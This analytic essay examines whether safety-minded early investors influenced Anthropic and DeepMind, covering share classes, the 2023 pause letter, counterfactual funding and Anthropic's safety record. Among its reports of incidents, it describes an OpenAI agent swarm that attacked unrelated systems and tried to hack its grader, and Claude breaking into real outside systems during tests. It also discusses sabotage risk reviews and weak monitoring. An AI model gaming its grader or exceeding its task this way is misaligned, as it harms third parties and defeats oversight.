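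The trust also might not win a serious dispute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the monitoring site AI Lab Watch, argued in 2024 that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published enough detail for outsiders to tell how easily. loops later found nothing in the charter that would let other shareholders override the trust. Turning Class T into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. loops thought that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't yet published.

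Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus in October 2026. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, outside shareholders can sue to enforce it only if they together hold at least 10% of the relevant votes, have held them continuously for a year, and keep them until the case ends. The trustees, the founders' company and Anthropic can enforce it separately. If the trustees neglected their duties, an early donor with a stake of one or two per cent would need several large shareholders to join them before a court would hear the complaint.

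A board with full legal authority over a company can still fail to control it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had that authority, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. One of the directors was Helen Toner, who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. Nearly all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and Toner was leaving the board. Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat from 5,000 employees, many of whom own stock.

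### What one per cent of the shares can vote

The stock market listing gave Anthropic five classes of shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
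| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Shareholders decide most matters by the general vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Class F is a single share that carries a majority of that vote, so the founders can fill all three seats when they agree. Issuing more stock can't dilute that majority, and the founders will keep it even after giving away the 80% of their equity that they have pledged.

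Suppose a donor owns 1% of the Class A shares. All the Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote, so the donor has

1% × 49.9% = 0.499%

which is a little under half of one per cent. The donor has no vote at all for the other four directors.

Owning 1% of the whole company gives slightly more of the vote, because some of the company's shares don't vote. Zinner puts Amazon's holding at 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google's at 13.4%. If all of that is Class N, Class A makes up at most 72% of the company, so 1% of the company is at least 1.4% of Class A (1 ÷ 0.72) and carries about 0.7% of the general vote. At the earlier upper estimate of 185 million of about 13.4 billion existing shares, Tallinn's holding would be roughly 2% of Class A and carry about 1% of the vote.

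These percentages hardly matter while the founders hold a majority. According to Anthropic's prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, buyers generally won't be able to affect the result "regardless of how they vote". The one exception is when most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share. Its votes then divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a donor with 1% of Class A would control a full 1% of the general vote instead of half that. Even then, the founders would control more than a sixth of the general vote through their own Class A shares. The Class F share disappears only if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it.

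A charity that holds the stock can't necessarily vote it. Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to filings described in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The nonprofit that now holds Moskovitz and Tuna's stake may vote its own shares, but it would hold only a minority of the votes, like every other shareholder.

Shareholders also have no direct part in deciding whether to release a model. Under Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, Sharma explains, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to accept the resulting plans. The board and the trust must also explicitly approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI poses much of the same risk anyway. A donor who wanted to stop a release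 would have to persuade one of these people, however many shares the donor held.

### The pause letter

The donors had so little formal power that their influence must have come mostly from persuasion. In a few cases, what a donor wanted and what the company did are both on record.

In the best-known case, Anthropic refused to sign the 2023 pause letter from Tallinn's own institute. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Anthropic added that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety.

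The refusal is weak evidence against influence, because a company with a rule against petitions would have refused whether or not Tallinn's arguments had persuaded its leaders. The letter asked for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Claude 2, which Anthropic released during the six months that the letter covered, was weaker than GPT-4, so the release didn't break the letter's terms. Better evidence would be what Anthropic was training in those months and whether it slowed down, but there is no sign that it did.

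More than three years later, Tallinn and the company still disagree. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that in December 2026 he told the BBC that AI systems are helping to build better AI systems and that "that process needs to stop". He would let people keep using existing models while training stopped. In the same week Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued against limiting pretraining loss, a proposed way of slowing the industry down. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it skills such as coding. Kaplan thought that a cap on loss alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. He also pointed out that a laboratory can make its loss look worse without weakening its model.

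Kaplan was objecting to a particular measure and not to every limit, so his position isn't the exact opposite of Tallinn's. Still, Tallinn wants AI development to stop, while Kaplan is arguing about how to limit it. When Tallinn gave the BBC an example of progress, he chose a government action, the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

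The result is more ambiguous for Tallinn's older proposal, a cap on the computing power that companies may use to train a model. An Anthropic founder said that most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, which is about the level at which US regulators once proposed to start scrutinizing models. Most of those models would have complied with a cap at that level, but they still became far more capable, which is what Tallinn wanted the cap to prevent.

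### The promise about the frontier

Moskovitz's case is more useful because it concerns something Anthropic could do without its competitors' agreement. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals on most common tests. Some readers of LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, were angry. Moskovitz had reportedly left a conversation with Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch".

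*Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post, defended the release on economic grounds. It argued that OpenAI could charge high prices and raise a great deal of money if it alone had the best model, but that each company would get less if several had equally good models, because investors wouldn't know which would win. Commenters replied that this missed the complaint, which was less about whether the release was dangerous than about whether Anthropic had told an investor one thing and done another.

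An Anthropic employee in the discussion said he had almost never heard of such a promise, although he had known the AI safety community since before the company existed and had often talked to Anthropic's senior staff before joining. He thought there had been an honest misunderstanding, which grew as people repeated it. Another commenter replied that a different employee had called the idea widespread in 2022. The first employee said people had then discussed the need to think carefully about releases, which had always been a general strategy and never a commitment.

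Other commenters suggested that the plan was real but changed in late 2022 or early 2023, after ChatGPT made AI a much more competitive business. This is plausible, since it fits both Gwern Branwen's impression in October 2022 and the company's pitch to investors the following year. On this account, nobody necessarily lied at the start.

Anthropic could still have corrected the impression once people were arguing about it in public. Three months later, when Anthropic released its next leading model, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the EA Forum complained that the company still hadn't clarified what it had committed to. The post accepted that there had been no firm public promise. But Anthropic had benefited from seeming more cautious than it was, and by the summer of 2024 its leaders must have known about the confusion.

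The episode weakens the argument that shares gave their owners influence, whoever was right about it. Moskovitz owned shares and could attend board meetings, yet Branwen, who wasn't an investor, came away with the same impression. If Amodei told both men roughly the same thing, the shares didn't give Moskovitz better information. There is also no sign that Moskovitz had asked for the promise, and Amodei may have been describing what the company already planned to do.

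Whether the plan had changed or had never existed, Moskovitz had no commitment he could enforce. Branwen had a little leverage because he could withhold his ideas, and he said he would probably stop offering them to Anthropic for a while.

### The listing, and who had leverage over it

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026 and went public in November. In between, Altman said that a stock market debut for OpenAI would be "ill-advised", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). So the company with more safety donors among its early shareholders went ahead with its listing. Altman may have had business reasons for waiting, so this doesn't show that OpenAI was being more careful.

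A summary on social media, citing the New York Times, says that Moskovitz asked Anthropic to delay listing its stock, but the evidence is thin. In his statement to the newspaper, he asked Anthropic and the other leading laboratories to slow down. That request was about developing AI, not selling shares, and a company can change how fast it trains whether or not it lists its stock. If he did ask for a delay, Anthropic either didn't grant one or granted one too short for outsiders to notice.

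Any such request would have been hard for Anthropic to grant. According to Zinner, the company had about $70.7 billion of contractual payments due in the twelve months after September 2026, nearly all for computing. The listing and the private sale alongside it raised about $117 billion after fees. If Anthropic had waited, it would have had to find that money elsewhere.

The same contracts show that outside leverage over Anthropic is more likely to come from its funders and suppliers. Google has no general vote, but it has promised Anthropic large sums under conditions, and Rijo reports that it can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Suppliers also have rights if Anthropic misses its rent on their equipment. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure the company. Still, a partner who controls the next payment can attach a condition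 to it. The early donors had that kind of leverage only before they handed over their money, when Anthropic was raising $124 million in total. They could have asked then for a written promise about the frontier, or a right to be consulted before the company changed its safety policy, but none is known to have got either.

### Influence that leaves no trace

A defender of the investors can say that the public record probably understates their influence. Refusals such as the one over the pause letter get into the news, but advice works best in private, and an investor who boasts about changing the chief executive's mind won't get to do it again. If Tallinn had once talked Amodei into delaying a model by two months, the public would have seen only the model's release.

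Tallinn and Amodei spoke privately when Amodei was leaving OpenAI, but Tallinn declined to tell Semafor what they had discussed. Outsiders cannot rule out that Tallinn also played a part in Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude.

But the founders' own concern for safety is a simpler explanation for the company's caution. Nolan notes that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. The founders might have delayed Claude without any encouragement from shareholders. Crediting the investors would require a case in which the founders changed their plans after an investor objected, and no such case is public.

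The lack of one should count for something, though not a great deal. Suppose one starts out thinking it equally likely that the investors had a real effect on the companies' decisions and that they didn't. Suppose also that a real effect would have stayed secret 60% of the time, and that if there was none, no convincing story of one would have appeared 95% of the time. These are guesses. Finding no story then lowers the chance that they had a real effect from 50% to

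0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.95) ≈ 39%

If real influence almost always stays secret, the chance barely falls.

Any influence the shareholders had in private probably wouldn't always stay secret. Former employees have talked to journalists about Anthropic's internal disputes, and the company's critics and defenders have argued for years over who said what to whom. Donors accused of financing a dangerous company would also have good reason to mention a success, even vaguely, but Tallinn told Semafor that his plan had failed.

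Outsiders without shares have sometimes visibly influenced the companies too. When Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy in 2023, it thanked ARC Evals, a small nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, for helping to develop the commitments. ARC Evals gained that influence by working out how to test whether a model could act on its own, which Anthropic needed to know.

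## Would the companies have been built anyway, and did they turn out safer?

The donors' money could have mattered even if they never changed a decision at DeepMind or Anthropic. It may have kept out investors who cared less about the dangers of AI, or let a company start sooner or grow larger than it otherwise would have. Which effect it had depends on how easily the founders could have raised the same money elsewhere. If the donors did help build a company, their impact also depends on whether that company has made AI development safer.

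### When an investor's money changes anything

Brest, Gilson and Wolfson (2018) argue in *How Investors Can (and Can't) Create Social Value* that owning shares in companies one approves of is much easier than changing what those companies do. They set two conditions for an investment to do good: the company has to produce the result the investor wants, and it has to produce more of it than it would have with money from people who care only about returns. For example, an investor who thinks mobile phones help the poor could back a risky phone start-up in a developing country, which may provide money the start-up can't get elsewhere, whereas buying AT&T shares on the stock exchange won't get phones to any more customers.

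An investor's money meets the second condition if it gives the company more capital than ordinary investors would supply, or capital on cheaper terms. The clearest case is when an investor accepts a worse deal than the market offers, which is in effect a gift to the company. The donors who first invested in Anthropic don't seem to have done this. Tallinn thinks venture capitalists might have paid a higher price. If he is right, the founders took the worse deal, selling shares a little too cheaply to get investors who wouldn't press them for profit.

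An investor who pays the full market price can still make a difference by spotting a company that others have overlooked. Tallinn and Moskovitz might have done this with Anthropic, since they knew its founders and had taken powerful AI seriously for years. Brest and colleagues advise skepticism about such claims, because professional investors compete fiercely for this kind of knowledge.

The growth of Tallinn's investment, at least 88-fold, does not prove that the market had overlooked Anthropic. Early investors usually pay a low price because most young companies fail, so the few that succeed bring enormous returns even if everyone judged the odds correctly. The $1 billion valuation that Wei Dai remembers would also have been high for a company with no product.

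An investor's involvement can also influence employees, customers and regulators, so the critics' objection about a trusted name could hold even if other investors would have supplied all the money.

### The break-even point

The earlier formula for the expected benefit of investing can be rewritten as a change in risk, meaning the chance of a catastrophe from AI in percentage points. If *q* is the chance that investors indifferent to the danger would have funded the company on the same schedule, then:

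change in risk = (1 − *q*) × effect of the company existing − *q* × benefit of a careful investor

In an invented example, the company's existence adds 0.5 percentage points of risk, having a careful investor instead of an indifferent one removes 0.05, and *q* is 0.9. The investor then changes the risk by 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.05, a very slight increase of 0.005 points. The investor lowers the risk only when *q* is above 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91.

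The table varies the assumptions. All the changes are in percentage points, and a minus sign means that the investment made the world safer.

| *q* | Company adds 0.5, careful investor removes 0.05 | Company adds 0.5, careful investor removes 0.005 | Company removes 0.5, careful investor removes 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.225 | +0.248 | −0.275 |
| 0.9 | +0.005 | +0.046 | −0.095 |
| 0.95 | −0.023 | +0.020 | −0.073 |
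| 0.99 | −0.045 | about 0 | −0.055 |

The middle column is probably the most realistic for someone who thinks Anthropic's existence is harmful. There is little sign that the donors changed any of the company's decisions, so the benefit of having them as owners may be very small. If that benefit is 0.005 points, the investor needs to be about 99% sure that others would have paid.

Another weakness of the displacement argument is that a donor may displace another donor. If Moskovitz had declined, another of the effective altruists whom Anthropic invited might have taken his place, and his being a careful investor would then have brought almost no benefit. The benefit is substantial only if a venture capitalist was next in line. The donors as a group could more plausibly claim to have kept venture capitalists out, but the group was also harder to replace than any single donor.

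### Who else would have paid for DeepMind

DeepMind's earliest backers, such as Thiel, were probably the hardest to replace. In February 2023 Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded at a time when hardly anyone respectable talked about general AI. So people who feared AI may well have affected whether DeepMind got started, though partly through introductions.

Tallinn's fund invested later, when DeepMind already had a team and other backers, including Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. By 2013 Facebook was reportedly trying to buy the company. An investor who ended up with about 1% was easy to replace by then, and *q* for Tallinn's money was probably above 0.95. If he sped DeepMind up at all, it was by very little.

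### Who else would have paid for Anthropic

Anthropic's founders were in a much stronger position in early 2021, thanks to their work on GPT-3. They had also quit their jobs before they had the money. Some former employees told Nolan about personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei, in addition to the dispute over safety. With those reasons for leaving, the founders would probably have started something even if Tallinn had said no.

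Money was also unusually easy to raise in 2021, when venture investment in American start-ups reached a record of more than $300 billion. Cohere, a language model company founded by former Google researchers, raised $40 million that September in a round led by Index Ventures, and another $125 million the following February. These rounds are the closest comparisons to Anthropic's, and they suggest that venture firms would have backed it. They don't show that anyone would have put $124 million into Anthropic at the start, three times what Cohere raised in its first large round.

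The 2022 Series B is a harder case. FTX alone put in $500 million, and Anthropic still had no product on the market. Inflection AI, which DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman helped start that year, raised about $225 million around the same time, so large sums were available to famous founders. But Anthropic got more than twice as much. Without FTX, it might have had perhaps half the money until Google's $300 million arrived. Most of that period would have been in 2022, when Anthropic was training the first versions of Claude.

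A reasonable guess is that without the donors, Anthropic had a 90 to 95% chance of raising enough to start in 2021, but only about a 60% chance of raising as much as it did in 2022. Without FTX's money, though, Anthropic would still have existed and grown more slowly, so the effect to put into the formula is smaller. If the extra speed added 0.1 percentage points of risk and a careful investor removed 0.05, the result is 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.05, a net increase in risk of 0.01 percentage points. On these guesses, Bankman-Fried's money was the hardest to replace, and his careful ownership also ended soonest.

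Many professional investors came in later. At the listing price, the venture firms Menlo and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock, more than Forbes's estimate of Tallinn's whole fortune, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. Yet in April 2024 another venture firm, Bessemer, warned in a memo that it could lose some or all of its money. Such warnings are fairly routine, but Anthropic's success did look much less certain beforehand.

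The final size of the public offering, including an option to sell extra shares, was $93.5 billion, about 750 times the Series A. The donors' money was trivial only if the later money would have come without it. Google invested in a company that had already trained a good model, and the early rounds had paid for the people and computers that produced it.

### Holding Claude back

If the donors did help to build Anthropic, whether their effect was good or bad depends on what Anthropic has done. Its best-known act of restraint was delaying the public release of Claude until March 2023, though it had a working version by the summer of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and set off a rush of investment and competing products.

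Anthropic made a commercial sacrifice by giving up the chance to release a chatbot first, but this delayed the race by at most a few months. Anthropic's existence may also have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was building a chatbot and hurried to release their own. If so, a careful competitor sped up the race before it had released a product, which is the kind of proliferation Tallinn had worried about.

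Without Anthropic, its founders and early staff would still have worked somewhere. OpenAI might have moved faster if it had kept them, since they were some of its best researchers, or several companies would have gained a little if they had scattered across the AI industry. Anthropic therefore sped up AI progress by less than the amount its own research contributed, though nobody can directly observe how much less.

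### How fast Anthropic is moving now

By 2026 Anthropic was no longer following the leaders. Staff from METR, the nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals, worked inside the company from August to October that year, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

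METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up, because Claude now does much of the work of building the next Claude. A similar calculation with models from every developer gave a speed-up of 1.4 times. Anthropic may therefore be accelerating more than the industry as a whole, but METR also considered more mundane explanations, such as benchmark scores that understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models.

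Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That may be true, but a company would also have commercial reasons to withhold such information.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that his strategy works best when Anthropic leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He accepts that this is a harm but thinks the company's record justifies it. The case for investing to help found Anthropic depends on him being right, because by his own account the harm and the benefit grow together.

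### What the other companies copied

The benefit is supposed to come through imitation. Amodei writes that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism is believable, and it answers the earlier doubt about whether researchers reward real precautions. But Amodei names no company or practice, and he is not a neutral source.

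The evidence on outside review is better. In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe through their own actions. METR reviewed the report. Holden Karnofsky, who had sat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy and by then worked at Anthropic, was one of the report's main authors. A LessWrong post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, called the report the first time a developer had made something like a safety case, a structured argument that a particular model is safe.

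Four months later, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a trial run by METR. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic may have made it easier for the others to agree, but METR also deserves a good part of the credit, and it could have approached them even if Anthropic had never existed. The credit is as hard to assign here as it is for the rivals' scaling policies.

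Anthropic has also dropped some of the commitments it hoped others would copy. Version 3 of its responsible scaling policy no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed this among his complaints, along with $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden many state laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

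Amodei replied with his own list of choices that had cost Anthropic money:

- supporting SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was unpopular
- putting strict biological safeguards on its models
- delaying Claude Mythos
- refusing to sell to companies based in China

He conceded that the company had handled some matters badly, defended the new scaling policy as necessary for flexibility, and called the computing deals ordinary business.

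Both lists are accurate but limited, and counting their items is a poor way to judge whether the companies turned out safer. The change to the scaling policy matters more than most of the items, because how much good a safer company does depends heavily on its willingness to stop when others won't. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is much harder to meet than the old one, which applied whenever the company couldn't show that a particular model was safe enough.

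### Amodei's proposals for slowing down

In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task, then tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

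1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever the others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. The United States and its allies seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian governments, with due attention to whether anyone could verify it.

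In November he added principles for a law that would require companies to assess their risks, submit to testing and audits, and let evaluators in. The law would also limit how fast AI could build its own successors, perhaps by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help make the next one. He still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

These proposals are probably the best evidence so far that a safety-minded company at the frontier can do something its critics can't. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, and competitors have more reason to take such proposals seriously when they come from the company with the most to lose. Karpf (2026) was less impressed, pointing out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He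 agrees that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous, but thinks that is a reason not to let the companies regulate themselves.

Amodei also thinks the 2023 pause letter from Tallinn's institute made little sense when it appeared. He argues that the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. If he is right, speeding up AI before 2023 did less damage than Ellen and other critics believe, because safety researchers would have learned little in the lost years.

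The same reasoning makes speed more harmful now. In Amodei's view, researchers' most useful time falls between the first models worth studying and the first ones too dangerous to study safely. If that period would have lasted four years at the 2024 pace, doubling the pace would cut it to two. This makes Anthropic's early years look better and its recent ones look worse, unless the proposals succeed.

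Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. Because OpenAI did this too, the slowdown is hard to credit to Anthropic's greater caution. Cotra also warns that nobody yet has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape control, which makes it hard to check any company's promise to slow down until it is safe.

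### METR's review of the risk

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low in February 2026 to low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR published its review of that rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public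 version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal report, without the wider access that METR later got. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part, but it removed nothing and the conclusions stayed the same. To the company's credit, it let a harsh judgement appear.

For an investor who backed Anthropic as the safer company, METR's reason matters more than its rating, because limited ability would protect the public just as well from a careless company's models. That protection will also end as the models improve. In November METR reviewed another part of the same report, on AI that does AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but thought they might already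 have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

Anthropic has also made basic mistakes. Between May 2025 and April 2026, it left its bioweapon filters off for a large set of conversations with contractors. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude broke into real outside computer systems after being told that it was in a simulation. The company that built the tests had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these cases. Staff found the fourth after noticing a gap in that search while gathering transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

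Anthropic's long list of published failures doesn't mean it is worse than its competitors, since a less open company might have kept such failures to itself. Amodei thinks OpenAI's incident was more severe than any of Anthropic's, although he has an obvious interest in saying so. Anthropic appears to be more open about danger than most of its rivals, and it has made some outside scrutiny normal, but it is also one of the main reasons they have to hurry. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether its proposals for slowing down become law, and that was still undecided in December 2026.

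### What DeepMind's record adds

DeepMind also held back a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. In September 2022 it published a paper on Sparrow, a chatbot that it had trained to follow a set of rules, but kept it as a research project. Two of the laboratories that Tallinn had funded were therefore holding back a chatbot that autumn. Their caution made little difference once OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google then rushed to catch up.

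DeepMind also shows that a careful company can speed up the field just by succeeding. Its early results helped bring about OpenAI, and Anthropic grew out of OpenAI. Someone considering an investment in Anthropic in 2021 therefore had good reason to expect that another impressive lab would attract more rivals.

DeepMind's safety policies have mostly changed along with those of the other companies. It published its framework for dangerous capabilities in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's, and Google took part in METR's trial in 2026. This roughly fits the safer-company argument, in which the newer company leads and the older one follows. It would also fit if governments and outside evaluators were pushing all the companies in the same direction.

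## Does a stake distort the judgement of its owner and of those the owner funds?

Outsiders who want to know how careful Anthropic is rely heavily on nonprofits that study AI risk, and many of those nonprofits depend on grants from the company's early investors. Some safety advocates say this makes the investors and their grantees go easy on Anthropic. Opponents of AI regulation say instead that the grants pay for alarm about AI, so that governments will pass rules that protect the investment.

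### Going easy on Anthropic

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which wants governments to halt frontier AI development. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) reports that she has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Some circumstantial evidence supports her accusation. Moskovitz and Tuna, who supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, invested in Anthropic's first round. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Coefficient Giving, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president and now works for Anthropic. He has publicly argued for finding measures that reduce risk without slowing the companies down, which a shareholder would also want.

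A funder's interests can affect its grantees even if nobody gives an order. Suppose a nonprofit gets $3 million of its $5 million budget from one foundation, and is considering writing a report that would embarrass a company the foundation partly owns. The director thinks there is only a 5% chance that the nonprofit would lose its grant over the report. The expected loss is 0.05 × $3 million, or $150,000, which may be more than the report costs to write. The director might drop the idea even though the foundation would have welcomed the report, and outsiders would never know it had been considered.

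This is the most worrying form of the charge and the hardest to test, since public lists of grants don't include reports that nobody wrote or critics who never applied because they expected a refusal.

### Paying for alarm

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, said in September 2026 that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He would rather let people sue over harm from AI than have a government body approve new models. That month he also told the leading laboratories to slow down if they were worried, without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). When Amodei outlined a law in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", a term for a company shaping the rules meant to restrain it, usually to its rivals'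 disadvantage.

Rules can protect a large company because much of the cost of obeying them is fixed. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a hypothetical law that cost every AI developer $50 million a year in testing and paperwork would take about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but half that of a start-up with revenue of $100 million. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

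The online commentator Kevin Bass (2026) extends the charge from the company to its donors. He says the Good Ventures Foundation holds Moskovitz's Anthropic stock, which grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. By his account, the foundation's money supports both METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, and the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalism about AI. He argues that as the shares rise, Tarbell can fund a larger number of frightening articles, which create demand for regulation, and METR gets to do the evaluating. He also argues that both organisations need Anthropic not to fail.

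Some of these links are real. Tarbell publishes Transformer, and Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. But Transformer disclosed this in the article that reported Elmore's accusation against Coefficient Giving. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it has turned down donations to stay impartial. METR's rule wouldn't exclude a foundation that merely owns AI shares, so if Bass is right about where the money comes from, an indirect tie remains.

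Sacks himself has extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group hostile to him. He could still be right about Anthropic, but anyone who dismisses Moskovitz's views because of his shares would have to dismiss Sacks's views too.

### Statements, grants and laws

The two charges lead to different expectations about what the owners would say and do.

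| | If owners shield Anthropic from criticism | If owners fund alarm to win protective rules |
|---|---|---|
| Their public statements | Praise or silence | Warnings about AI, with Anthropic as the responsible company |
| Their grants | Little for groups that attack Anthropic or want AI halted | Plenty for groups that frighten the public, little for those that attack Anthropic |
| Laws they support | Light ones | Strict ones that cost rivals more than Anthropic |

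The owners have repeatedly criticised Anthropic itself, which is not what either theory would lead us to expect. According to the New York Times report that Jacobine reproduces, Moskovitz has posted several times on social media that Anthropic is moving too fast for society to control. He repeated the criticism on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Tallinn wants the training of more advanced models to stop. If most of his estimated $18 billion is in Anthropic, a law that halved its share price would cost him up to $9 billion.

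A freeze on training would almost certainly lower the price of Anthropic's shares. The company owes tens of billions of dollars for computing that it ordered largely to grow, and investors who valued it at $1.5 trillion were paying mostly for future products. A freeze could still suit the company with the best models, as someone who believes in regulatory capture might argue, since it would keep its lead and save the cost of building the next model.

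The donors have also funded people who attack Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the day the company set its share price, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, for which Coefficient Giving had recently approved $160 million; Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute that Tallinn co-founded; and Nate Soares of MIRI. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, joined them and announced the statement under the title *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Open Philanthropy had given the center several million dollars in 2022 and 2023.

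Irving's signature is good evidence that a large grant doesn't stop its recipient from speaking out. It is weaker evidence about Coefficient Giving, which approved the grant before he signed. Its response to Resolution's next grant request will be a better test. The Future of Life Institute has less to fear than most critics because its largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

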